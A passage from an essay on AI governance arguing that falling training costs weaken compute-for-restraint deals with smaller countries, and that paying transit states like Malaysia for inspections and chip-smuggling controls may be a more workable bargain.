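Better algorithms weaken that reasoning. If the compute needed to match a given model fell sixfold every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 4.6 × 10^23 in three years. One thousand H100-equivalents, which cost $25 million at today's price, could then train it in 13 days. A supplier that considers such a model dangerous would have to get promises from many more countries, and could probably offer them less if it did so before they had programs to give up.

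Poor and small states can also help in ways that have little to do with their own AI programs. They can admit inspectors, refuse to host developers fleeing regulation elsewhere, and stop chip smuggling through their ports. The November export rule shows that the US government already worries about chips passing through Malaysia and Singapore. Paying such countries for customs checks and inspections might be easier to justify to American voters than paying them to forgo frontier AI that they couldn't develop anyway.

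That would be a different bargain from compute for restraint, and it would favor countries on trade routes. Malaysia could ask for a lot, while Malawi, landlocked and far from the chip trade, could not. A supplier that wanted nearly every country in the agreement would have to offer them all a minimum quota, and more to those whose cooperation it particularly needed. Small states would get better terms by demanding that minimum together. According to a UN report that Dennis and colleagues cite, 118 countries were party to none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN.
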